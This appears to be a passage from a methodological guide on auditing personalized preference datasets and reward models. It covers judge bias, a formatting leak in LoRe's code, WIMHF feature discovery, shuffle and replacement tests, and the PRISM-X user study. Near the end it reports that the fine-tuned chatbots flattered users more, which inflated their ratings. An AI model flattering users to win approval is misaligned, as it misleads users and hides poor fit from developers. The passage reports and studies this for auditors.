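Let $y_0$ be the response of a model that doesn't use the user's history. The theorem has two assumptions:

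- Every entry of $C$ has an average of zero.
- $C$ is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the response $y_0$.

Substituting the formula for the preferences into the reward and taking the expected value gives

$$E[r] = \sum_{j,i} E\big[C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big]$$

By the second assumption, $C_{ji}$ is independent of the other two factors, so the expected value of the product splits into two parts:

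$$E[r] = \sum_{j,i} E[C_{ji}]\;E\big[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big] = 0$$

The first assumption makes the first part zero. The second part can be anything, so the result holds for any judge, however biased.

For example, suppose a judge rates every response from a certain model 8 for persuasiveness. If enthusiastic users like persuasion in half of the runs and dislike it in the other half, the model earns 8 from an enthusiastic user when they like it and −8 when they don't. A judge that always gave 3 would produce rewards of 3 and −3. The average is zero in both cases, but the reward in a single run isn't, so researchers need several runs. Spohn and colleagues averaged over ten runs.

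They also prove that a model without access to the history wins exactly half of its comparisons with another such model, counting ties as half a win. This result requires each set of preferences to be exactly as likely as its opposite. An average of zero is not enough, because a preference that is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time averages zero but is negative three-quarters of the time.

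The second assumption can fail if a model has been trained on feedback from the current run. If most users in that run happened to like persuasion, a model could learn to be persuasive with everyone and earn a positive reward without personalizing. The prompt can also reveal what the user is like, since the benchmark generates new prompts in the user's style. A trained model could then recognize an enthusiastic user from the current prompt without her history.

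Adding random signs to PersonalLLM would be harder. If a reward model could have a negative weight, users would no longer always agree when all ten models prefer the same response, but some users would prefer inaccurate or unhelpful answers. Spohn and colleagues avoid this by using styles where either direction could suit someone, such as elaborate or brief answers.

### What random signs leave untouched

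The theorem guarantees that a model that ignores the user gains nothing from the judge's bias, but not that a model that adapts to the user will gain anything. If the judge can't detect a style and gives every response the same rating, a perfectly personalized response scores no higher than a generic one. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model didn't personalize or that the judge didn't detect it.

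Spohn and colleagues partly address this by testing a model that is given each user's strongest preference. With Qwen3.5-27B, this model won against the generic version 2.88 times as often as it lost, so the judge could detect at least some of the differences. The best method that inferred the preference from earlier messages won 1.79 times as often as it lost.

The judge's bias can still raise the scores of a model that does personalize. If the judge scores a confident tone as persuasive, a model can be rewarded for sounding confident with users who like persuasion, whether or not people would find it persuasive. The benchmark measures how well a model infers preferences as this judge scores them, and human ratings would be needed to check those scores.

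The choice of styles also excludes some shared defaults. Spohn and colleagues began with 112 candidate styles, dropped those on which the judge gave nearly the same rating to almost every response, and chose ten of the remaining 88 that were as distinct as possible. The filter makes sense because the dropped styles provide no signal, but a style may get uniform ratings because the judge can't detect it or because the sampled responses never varied in it. The benchmark can't show whether users would care about either kind of style.

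The users are artificial too. The model that judges the responses also rewrote the users' prompts to show their traits, and its writing is quite stereotyped. The phrase "bit nervous" was over 16,000 times as common in anxious users' prompts as in the comparison prompts. Real anxious people are surely harder to recognize. Random preferences also remove any real link between how people write and what they like, so a method that uses such links well gets no credit for it.

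### Testing a judge before relying on it

An auditor can test a judge by writing a small set of response pairs, one for each feature that matters. The two responses in a pair differ only in that feature, such as a religious and a secular answer of equal length and quality. The judge chooses between them twice, once for a user who wants the feature and once for a user who doesn't. If it picks the same response both times, it can't represent both users. The auditor should also swap the order of the responses, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

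To test for fake personalization, the auditor can reuse the instruction that tells a model to write as if it knew the user. If the judge prefers the resulting answer to a generic one, the same effect may explain part of any real personalization method's advantage.

Finally, the people whose choices are in the dataset should rate a sample of responses without knowing which are personalized. About 400 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a preference to within 5 percentage points. That is too few to assess each user separately, but it would show whether the judge overrates personalized responses on average. If the original users are unavailable, other people can rate the responses on their behalf, and the auditor should report how often those people agree with each other.

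## Testing the data for defaults that nobody documented

Some defaults are missing from the documentation because nobody chose them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a paper from November 2026, describes one in the published code for LoRe, a method for training personalized reward models. The code saved each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, so every rejected response reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen response for any user and prompt by avoiding the brackets. The test data had the same fault, and accuracy on it was about 98%. When the researchers formatted both responses alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe builds on.

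Anyone who had printed a few pairs would have seen the brackets. Most unplanned patterns are harder to spot by eye, so an auditor needs a way to search for them.

### Searching for the ways responses differ

Movva and colleagues built What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF) for this kind of search. An embedding model first turns each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives

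$$e_\Delta = e_1 - e_2$$

which represents how the two responses differ. Whatever they have in common cancels, just as an equal feature cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The individual numbers in $e_\Delta$ mean little to a reader. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from a short list of features:

$$e_\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j$$

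Here $d_j$ is the direction that the network learns for feature $j$, and $z_j$ measures how much the two responses differ in that feature. It is positive when the first response has more of the feature and negative when the second has more. The network can use only about four of the 32 features per pair on average, which pushes it towards learning differences that recur across many pairs.

Next, GPT-5 puts each feature into words by reading five pairs with high values of it and describing what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with $z_j$. About 20 of the 32 features pass on average. With 300 pairs, a correlation of only about 0.2 is enough to pass, so an auditor should treat each description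 as a rough label and read some of the pairs behind it.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in word count constant. Only this regression uses the labels, so a dataset builder can find and describe the features in the candidate responses, and generate new responses if an important contrast is missing, before paying annotators.

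### How much the features capture

Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's choices the features explain by comparing the features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. They measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The share was 93% in Chatbot Arena, 77% in PRISM and about 70% in Community Alignment. It was only 30% in HH-RLHF, so most of what predicts choices in that dataset is missing from its list of features.

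Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, which allowed another check. In 60% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the features on which the pair differed. For randomly chosen features that did not differ, the figure was 33%. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

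These checks support the features on the list, but they can't show that the list is complete. Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment when they used 32 features, and 72 when they used 128. They prefer 32 because longer lists contain more duplicates. For an auditor looking for gaps, an omission is worse than a duplicate, so the auditor should try the longer list too. Movva and colleagues also removed all non-English conversations, which make up about two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons.

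### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

These are some of the features that WIMHF found in PRISM and Community Alignment:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | 23% |
| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | 15% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% |
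| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Sustainable, eco-friendly options | 13% |

Responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and refusal, while those in Community Alignment differ mainly in topic and values. A company would learn more from PRISM if it wants to know whether its customers mind a chatbot that talks about being an AI, and more from Community Alignment if it plans to recommend holidays.

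The contrast has exceptions. Some PRISM features concern content, such as whether a response gives real information about abortion. In Community Alignment, the feature with the largest effect on choices is stylistic, with prose responses winning 48 percentage points less often than responses with lists.

WIMHF also found a side effect that Community Alignment's documentation doesn't mention. Responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The response pairs suggest that annotators were rejecting unwanted advice rather than environmentalism. For instance, when someone asked for a stylish outfit for a formal event, one response told them to rent or buy second-hand. The instruction to represent diverse values had probably prompted such advice. A reward model trained on these choices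 could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### Telling agreement from lack of evidence

The regression above gives one effect per feature for everybody. To find out whether users differ, an auditor can let each user depart from the shared effect:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{user } u \text{ picks } y_1) = \sum_j (\beta_j + b_{uj})\,z_j$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the inverse of the logistic function $\sigma$. The shared taste for feature $j$ is $\beta_j$, and $b_{uj}$ is how far user $u$ departs from it. The model treats the departures as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau_j$, so a large $\tau_j$ means users disagree about the feature.

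If feature $j$ never differs within a user's pairs, the model estimates her departure from the average as 0, as it would for someone whose taste is average, although the two estimates differ in uncertainty.

This table shows roughly what 1,000 users' choices could reveal about $\tau_j$ in an invented dataset. The feature is either present or absent in each response, and most users' choices are fairly evenly split.

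| Pairs per user that differ in the feature | True $\tau_j$ | 95% range for $\tau_j$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.37 to 0.43 | Users differ |
| 40 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | Users agree |
| 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Too little evidence |
| 0 | Any value | No limit | No evidence |

The best estimate of $\tau_j$ could be zero in each of the last three rows, so an auditor who reports only that estimate would conclude that users agree in all three. The third row is common because a typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons.

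Movva and colleagues fitted a model like this to Community Alignment, one feature at a time. Annotators disagreed most about prose versus lists. The average effect of prose was −0.37, but $\tau_j$ was 0.42, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. Direct, practical suggestions had an average effect of 0.39 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.22. Under the normal distribution, only about 4% of annotators would prefer responses without them, so one setting could suit nearly everyone. For responses that leave out food and cooking, both numbers were close to zero, which suggests that most annotators didn't care.

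Fitting one feature at a time can misattribute one feature's effect to another that often appears with it. Fitting all the features together would separate their effects, but Movva and colleagues note that Community Alignment has too few records per annotator to estimate many personal effects at once.

### Splitting a reward model into shared and personal parts

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that gives the November 2026 paper its title, makes a similar split without naming any features. It scores a response for user $u$ as

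$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the response. The matrix $V$ picks out a few directions, eight in the main setup. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s departure from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero turns the personalized model into a shared one, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much personalization contributes.

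On Community Alignment, with 200 annotators and a median of 225 pairs each, the full model reached about 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. The personal part contributed nothing measurable, since setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Focusing on the annotators with the most data didn't help, and neither did removing the penalty that keeps $\delta_u$ small. For 60 new annotators, learning $\delta_u$ lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five pairs and by 0.5 points with 50. The personal part didn't help on PRISM either, where each participant supplied far less data.

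This result can be consistent with the finding that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer prose, because even a clear difference in taste may add little accuracy. In 16% of pairs, one response is in prose and the other uses lists, so those annotators' choices on such pairs make up only about 3% of all choices. If they pick prose 65% of the time, predicting prose for them instead of lists raises accuracy on these choices by 30 points, or 0.9 points overall. A method that has to estimate eight numbers per user could easily lose a gain of that size to noise. Movva and colleagues personalized only this feature and found a small gain, with AUC rising by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations per annotator.

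### Shuffling users within a topic

A more direct way to test whether the user matters is to give a model the wrong user's information. The auditor trains a personalized model as usual, freezes it, and swaps each user's identifier or history with that of another user who asks about the same topics. She then compares the model's accuracy on new choices under the correct and shuffled assignments. Under the null hypothesis that the user's identity makes no difference within a topic, the correct assignment should score about the same as the shuffled ones.

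Suppose an auditor gets these results on 10,000 choices:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled: trained without user identifiers | 65% |
| Personalized, users shuffled within topic | 66% on average, 65.4–66.6% over 100 shuffles |
| Personalized, correct users | 68% |

None of the 100 shuffles reaches 68%, so the probability of such a result under the null hypothesis is about 1 in 101. The personalized model beats the pooled one by 3 points, but only 2 of those points depend on having the right user. The model would gain the remaining point with any user who has the same topics, perhaps because it can use the identifier to predict the kind of question.

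The number of choices matters too. If the correct and shuffled versions make different predictions on 10% of choices, the margin of error on the 2-point effect is about 0.6 points with 10,000 choices and about 2 points, as large as the effect itself, with 1,000. Both margins would be wider if a few users supplied most of the choices.

The test's results can be greatly exaggerated if it doesn't match on topic. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a task where a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history.

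| History that the model receives | Accuracy | Below the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| None, with a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% | 4.8 points |

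Replacing a user's history with another user's, chosen at random, lowers the score by 10 points, but a model trained without histories scores only 2.3 points lower. Most of the 10-point drop is therefore damage from a misleading history. Removing the history only at test time also exaggerates its value, because the model has learned to rely on having one. An auditor should therefore train the pooled model separately, as in the worked example. Topic probably matters more for sorting news than for choosing between chatbot responses, so these proportions may not carry over to preference data.

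The same study shows why the test should include people who weren't in the training data. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users the model had trained on, but by 0.65 points (range −1.1 to 2.2) for new users. The model may have partly learned to recognise familiar users instead of learning how to use a history.

A model can also depend heavily on the user without serving her any better. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, studied video recommenders that learn how much weight each user gives to different kinds of information, such as a video's images or text. On one dataset, swapping users' weights lowered one recommender's accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the recommender was already 0.7 points worse than a version with the same weights for everyone. It computed the weights from the same user description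 that it used for everything else, so a swap disrupted more than the weights. When the weights had a separate description, a swap lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. To show useful personalization, a model therefore has to outperform the pooled model as well as its own results with shuffled users.

Swapping users' identifiers before training makes the test meaningless. If an auditor puts all of Anna's records under Ben's identifier and all of Ben's under Anna's, the model learns Anna's taste under Ben's name and performs as well as it would have without the swap. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by swapping only after training. Shuffling individual records before training would also work, because each identifier would then cover a mixture of people.

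Results for individual users can also mislead when each user has few test examples. In the news task, each user had only about five test articles, and a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect. This doesn't show that personalization mattered to only a small minority, because the results were almost as concentrated when Romanova and colleagues simulated users who all had the same underlying effect.

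### Replacing one setting

Shuffling users can't test a setting that they all share, because the shuffle leaves it unchanged. Psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and traits, has long dealt with this problem. In its generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could vary, such as the rater or the occasion. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains that a facet is fixed if the study includes every condition to which the researchers want to generalize, and random if they could have swapped the conditions for another set of the same size. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* points out that a measurement's estimated reliability depends on which facets count as random.

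Suppose, for example, that a dataset gives each user a score for how much she likes long answers, and that all the answers come from Llama. The variance of these scores has three parts: $\sigma^2_u = 4$ for tastes that hold whichever model writes the answer, $\sigma^2_{um} = 3$ for tastes specific to one model's long answers, and $\sigma^2_e = 3$ for noise. If the conclusions concern only Llama, the reliability is

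$$\frac{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2_{um}}{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2_{um} + \sigma^2_e} = \frac{4+3}{10} = 0.7$$

For conclusions about chatbots in general, tastes specific to Llama count as error, and the reliability is only $4/10 = 0.4$. Repeated measurements with Llama can show that the two kinds of taste add up to 7, but not how much of that total would remain with a different model. Measuring that requires collecting choices with another model.

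In a replacement test, the auditor changes one setting and keeps the prompts, users and labelling procedure the same. Regenerating PRISM's candidates with one model and an instruction to be diverse was a test of this kind. To establish the null, the auditor runs the original pipeline twice and measures how much the results differ. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same settings and random seed, accuracy still moved from 74.5% to 73.5%.

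The Reward Basis Decomposition paper includes a replacement test and a baseline for chance variation. To find out which concepts a reward model favours, the researchers had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as confidence, and computed a direction for each concept from the pairs. They then repeated this for six concepts with the same prompts and a different writer. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (identical directions), the agreement between the two writers averaged only 0.67. Two halves of a single writer's pairs agreed at about 0.95, so chance variation can't explain the gap. For repetition, the agreement between writers was negative (−0.25), which an analyst who used only one writer could not have noticed.

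Replacement tests can mislead because changing one setting can change several features of the responses. Removing a length limit also leaves more room for caveats and headings, and replacing the generating model changes which requests are refused as well as the style. The auditor should measure these other features before and after the change, or she may attribute the result to the wrong one. The new responses also need new preference labels, which cost money if people provide them and introduce the judge's own defaults if a model does.

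An auditor can avoid using labels by checking only which features begin to vary in the new candidates. She can train one autoencoder on the old and new candidates together, since separate autoencoders would produce features that don't match, and then compare how often each feature differs within pairs in each set. A setting that has little effect in one combination may still have a large effect in another. For example, a new system prompt might change nothing under a 50-word limit but a great deal without the limit.

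*Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* notes that a fixed facet whose conditions aren't interchangeable needs a separate analysis for each condition. For a preference dataset, that means reporting results separately for each generating model if the models write very differently, because an average across them might not describe any of them.

### Adding an artificial user

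An auditor can also check whether a dataset could have captured an unusual user's preference. She invents a user with a known preference, such as always choosing the more traditional response, and applies it to the dataset's real response pairs. If neither response is more traditional, the artificial user picks at random. The artificial user should have no more records than a real one. The auditor then runs the personalization method and checks whether it finds the preference. As a baseline, she adds other artificial users who see the same pairs but always pick at random, and counts how often the method finds the same preference in them.

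If the artificial user's records include five pairs in which only one response is traditional, she picks the traditional response all five times. A user who picks at random would do the same with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, so about 31 of 1,000 such users would match her choices on these pairs. Even a perfect method couldn't reliably single her out, even though her preference is as strong as possible. With 20 such pairs, the probability that a random user matches her would be about one in a million.

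A method that detects a strong planted preference may miss a weak one. Zheng and colleagues planted preferences at four strengths in their recommenders and measured how well the learned weights revealed each user's preference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose steadily with strength, from 0.57 to 0.89 on one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 on another. They conclude that the test would have detected real user-specific preferences if there had been any. That is convincing for strong preferences, but the test could have missed weak ones, because 0.57 is close to chance.

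Reward Basis Decomposition planted preferences in PRISM by dividing the users into two groups with opposite tastes and adding a matching signal to the numbers that represent each pair of responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so about 15 pairs per user were enough to learn a preference of that kind. The weakest added signal was half as large as the typical difference between two real responses, and most individual tastes are surely subtler. The paper acknowledges that this test doesn't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that take a different form.

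Their test also can't reveal a shared default, because it changed the responses' representations as well as the choices, and so added the contrast that a default would have removed. To find out whether PRISM's own responses contain enough contrast, an auditor has to keep those responses unchanged and replace only the choices with made-up ones.

### Features that no response contains

If no response in a dataset uses humour, humour never contributes to $e_\Delta$, and the autoencoder can't list it. Shuffling the users won't reveal the gap either. Adding an artificial user who prefers humour would, but only an auditor who had already thought of humour would add one. The same is true of a feature that every response has to the same degree, such as politeness. The auditor therefore needs a list of candidate features from outside the dataset.

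Other preference datasets are a good source of features to check for. Movva and colleagues took 12 general features, including flippant jokes and emotional support, and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, so people in different settings respond to them differently. Movva and colleagues left out any combination of feature and dataset in which the feature appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs. Those combinations are the most useful for an audit because they show which features one dataset lacks and another has.

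Surveys of values can add items that no preference dataset contains, as the World Values Survey did for traditional and secular answers. People's own requests are another source, such as the qualities that PRISM's participants added to the researchers' list. Asking a language model for ideas is quicker, but its suggestions may have the same gaps as its responses.

For each item on the list, the auditor should write a few responses that have the feature and mix them into a sample from the dataset. If the detector finds the planted responses and no others, the feature is probably absent or very rare. If it misses the planted responses, the auditor needs to fix the detector before drawing conclusions about the data.

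## Reading a personalization score and reporting its limits

A personalized model that predicts 87% of users' choices could be excellent or useless, depending on how many of those choices a single model for all users would predict and how often users would make the same choices again. Dong and colleagues propose measuring both before comparing methods.

### Measuring the dataset first

Besides the room for personalization, they use four measures to describe a dataset:

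- Contested pairs: the share of response pairs on which at least one user's choice differs from the others'.
- Strongly contested pairs: the share on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority.
- Agreement with the majority: how often each user's choice matches the majority's. Anyone below 50% counts as a minority user.
- Self-consistency: how stable a user's choices are over time and in similar situations.

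| Dataset | Users | Contested | Strongly contested | Agreement with the majority (lowest to highest user) | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 100% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 100% |

TL;DR contains people's judgements of Reddit summaries, from the five annotators who judged the most. The other two datasets have simulated users. For PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues treated each of eight reward models as a user.

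The share of contested pairs depends on the number of users as well as their tastes. If each user independently departs from the usual choice on 5% of pairs, about 23% of pairs are contested with five users and 40% with ten. A single unusual user can also raise the share a lot. One of PersonalLLM's users matches the majority on only 33% of pairs, so that user alone makes about 67% of pairs contested.

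This user's scores may have the wrong sign. One of PersonalLLM's original ten reward models is a cost model whose scores may need to be reversed, and if hers were reversed, she would match the majority about 67% of the time. Dong and colleagues treat her as an example of a minority viewpoint, but an auditor should rule out a sign error before drawing conclusions about minorities.

Agreement with the majority looks too high in small groups, because each user's own vote helps decide the majority. Five people who chose by tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time, not 50%. Comparing each user with the majority of the other users avoids this.

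### How consistent users are

The simulated users are consistent by construction. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so a user made from one always repeats the same choice. GPT-4, which labelled P-SOUPS, might give some different labels on a second try, but the dataset has only its first answer.

People are less consistent, especially when they don't care much about the subject or the responses are nearly equal. Dong and colleagues note that survey researchers accept a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9, and infer that people's consistency in preference data probably doesn't exceed 0.9. That is a reasonable guess, but a reliability coefficient isn't the percentage of choices a person would repeat.

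*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test of how consistently people repeat their own choices. Ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Their choices were less stable where they had first called one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on clear preferences. This makes the test less noisy, but its score doesn't measure how well a model predicts slight preferences.

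### Working out the room

Suppose the best model for everyone predicts 84% of choices, and users' inconsistency limits any model to 90%. Personalization can then add at most

$$90 - 84 = 6 \text{ points}$$

A personalized model that reaches 87% has gained three points, which is half of the possible gain. If a model reached 98%, either the limit would be wrong or the data would reveal the answers, as the brackets did in LoRe's code.

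The limit can be higher than the share of choices that users repeat. If users are certain about 80% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they repeat 90% of their choices, and no model can predict more than 90%. If they instead pick their preferred response 94.7% of the time on every pair, they also repeat 90% of their choices, but a model could predict up to 94.7%. A 90% match on retest therefore leaves between 6 and about 11 points in this example.

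TL;DR seems to be a similar case. If all five annotators judged every pair, the table implies that they were unanimous on 51% of pairs, split 4–1 on 22% and split 3–2 on 27%. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right in

$$0.51 + 0.22 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.6 \approx 85\%$$

of cases. With a limit of 90%, only about five points would remain.

Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared eight methods, most built on a small Llama model. All but one performed about equally well on TL;DR, but the gap between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. The best method, which learns shared and individual preferences together, beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. However, it served PersonalLLM's unusual user less well than the separate model, which preserved that user's preferences.

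Fine-tuning a reward model to predict individual users' choices can make it worse at other tasks, which a personalization score alone does not measure. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Fine-tuning on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS improved its predictions of users' choices but lowered its safety and reasoning results by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on TL;DR barely changed those results. Because any further training can erode earlier skills, showing that personalization caused the loss would also require fine-tuning the same model on choices pooled across users.

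### Testing personalized models on their own users

Predicting choices between existing responses is also easier than writing responses that a person likes. *PRISM-X* tested the second task. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.
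- The pooled model was the same Llama, fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The individual model used the same Llama and the same choices, but also learned a numerical description of each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its instructions contained either the participant's demographics or those plus her written wishes and a GPT-4o summary of her preferences.

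Each participant completed four rounds. Three used PRISM's original instructions, and the fourth asked for a conversation about emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one opening message and picked their favourite of four models' responses. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

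| Model | Favourite first response | Rating compared with the generic model | The same, adjusted for length | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting, but most of the benefit came from other people's data. The pooled model had three-quarters of the individual model's advantage in ratings, and the difference between the two was small but statistically significant, at 1.5 points out of 100. Participants ranked the individual model above the pooled one only 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about two points.

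Participants also picked the first response that felt most personalized to them. The individual model had no significant lead over the pooled one here either, and in 79% of trials the response people picked was also their favourite. People may call a response personal because they like it, so their impression is weak evidence that a model has used anything about them.

Response length explains part of the results. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.57. Adjusting for length halves the individual model's lead over the pooled one in ratings and removes it in the rankings. This may overcorrect, because people also talk longer with models they like.

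According to an automatic grader, both fine-tuned models also flattered users more and acted more like friends. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits, so a developer who saw only the ratings could mistake the effect of these traits for a better fit to each user.

The researchers used small open models and didn't optimize the instructions, and the prompted model's shorter answers account for much of its disadvantage. Its result therefore doesn't show that prompting fails in general.

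### The same study with simulated users

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, self-description and written wishes for how AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

Both versions reproduced the overall ranking well, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the human and simulated scores. With only four models, though, these correlations mostly reflect the large gap between the fine-tuned models and the other two. The version that was given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, the opposite of the human result on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

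Agreement with each person was much lower. The last column of this table converts the study's rank correlations into percentages, assuming no ties.

| Compared with a person's ranking | Same favourite | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

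The simulated users who held their own conversations did no better than always naming the individual model as the favourite, which would be right about a third of the time. The bottom row shows that people aren't fully consistent even within one session. That row is the fairest available limit for the simulation, although it compares two ways of asking a question rather than the same question asked twice.

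The simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while groups of conversations about abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news came only from real people. In all four rounds, simulated users' messages were more alike than real people's, and the difference was largest for emotional wellbeing. A developer who tested a model only on these simulated users would see little of what real people discuss with it.

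GPT-4o's rankings also depended on position. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o's tendencies are shared across simulated users because the same model simulates every user. Newer simulators may do better than this simple use of GPT-4o, but they would need the same comparison with individuals.

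Training a reward model on human ratings may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained several small reward models this way in their study of responses that mention facts about the user. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, similar to the scores of the better language-model judges. The researchers conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

### Why individual training added so little

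The small difference between the pooled and individual models has at least four possible explanations.

People may largely agree about what makes a good response. The pooled model's success supports this, and so does PRISM's survey, in which most participants valued factuality and fluency. But in their written wishes, participants disagreed about whether answers should be brief or expansive and how much a model should restrict content. If these wishes affect their choices, there is something to personalize.

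There may be too little data per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that each PRISM user has relatively few conversations. But more data may not be enough, since the personal part of Reward Basis Decomposition didn't help on Community Alignment either, where annotators made far more comparisons.

The method may also be weak. It describes each participant as a mixture of ten shared components, and half of its training objective does not depend on who the participant is. The researchers trained it for only one pass through the data, so each comparison could adjust a participant's description only once.

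Finally, the original responses may have hidden differences between participants' preferences. PRISM's 50-word limit made it hard for participants to show a taste for long explanations. All four models in the follow-up had the same limit, so the individual model had little freedom to give long explanations. Participants also had little chance to show a preference for values that the original 21 models rarely expressed.

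Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same people more comparisons, more varied candidates, or both, and retraining the same method each time. They could also add artificial users with a known preference to the original data. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true.

| Main cause | More comparisons per person | More varied candidates | Artificial user's preference |
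|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | Little extra gain | Little extra gain | The method finds it |
| Too little data | Larger gain | Little extra gain | The method finds it only with more records |
| Weak method | Little extra gain | Little extra gain | The method misses it even with ample data and contrast |
| Candidates hid differences | Little extra gain | Larger gain | The method misses it if the candidates lack contrast |

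Several causes probably work together. Varied candidates might help only once each person has made enough comparisons, so the researchers should also test both changes at once.

The pooled model may also have adapted to people through their prompts, especially if participants returned to the same topics in the same style, as the researchers suggest. Testing all participants on shared prompts would reduce this advantage. Adding a fifth model that receives another participant's description instead of the person's own would show how much of the remaining lead depends on having the right person's description.

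Until someone runs these tests, the result supports only the conclusion that this method, trained on these choices, added little to pooled training. It doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing from a chatbot.

### What a score below 76% covers

On *Personalized RewardBench*, no model scored above 75.94% in any of three subject areas. The benchmark's design gives reason to doubt that these scores measure how well today's reward models understand individual users.

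The new benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. They come from LaMP-QA, an earlier question-answering benchmark. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains that LaMP-QA's grading criteria are key points extracted from the narrative that accompanies each question. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. A reward model counts as correct if it prefers the first answer.

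The researchers withheld the user's history in the main results because most reward models aren't trained to use it. The score therefore measures how well a model can predict a user's needs from the question alone.

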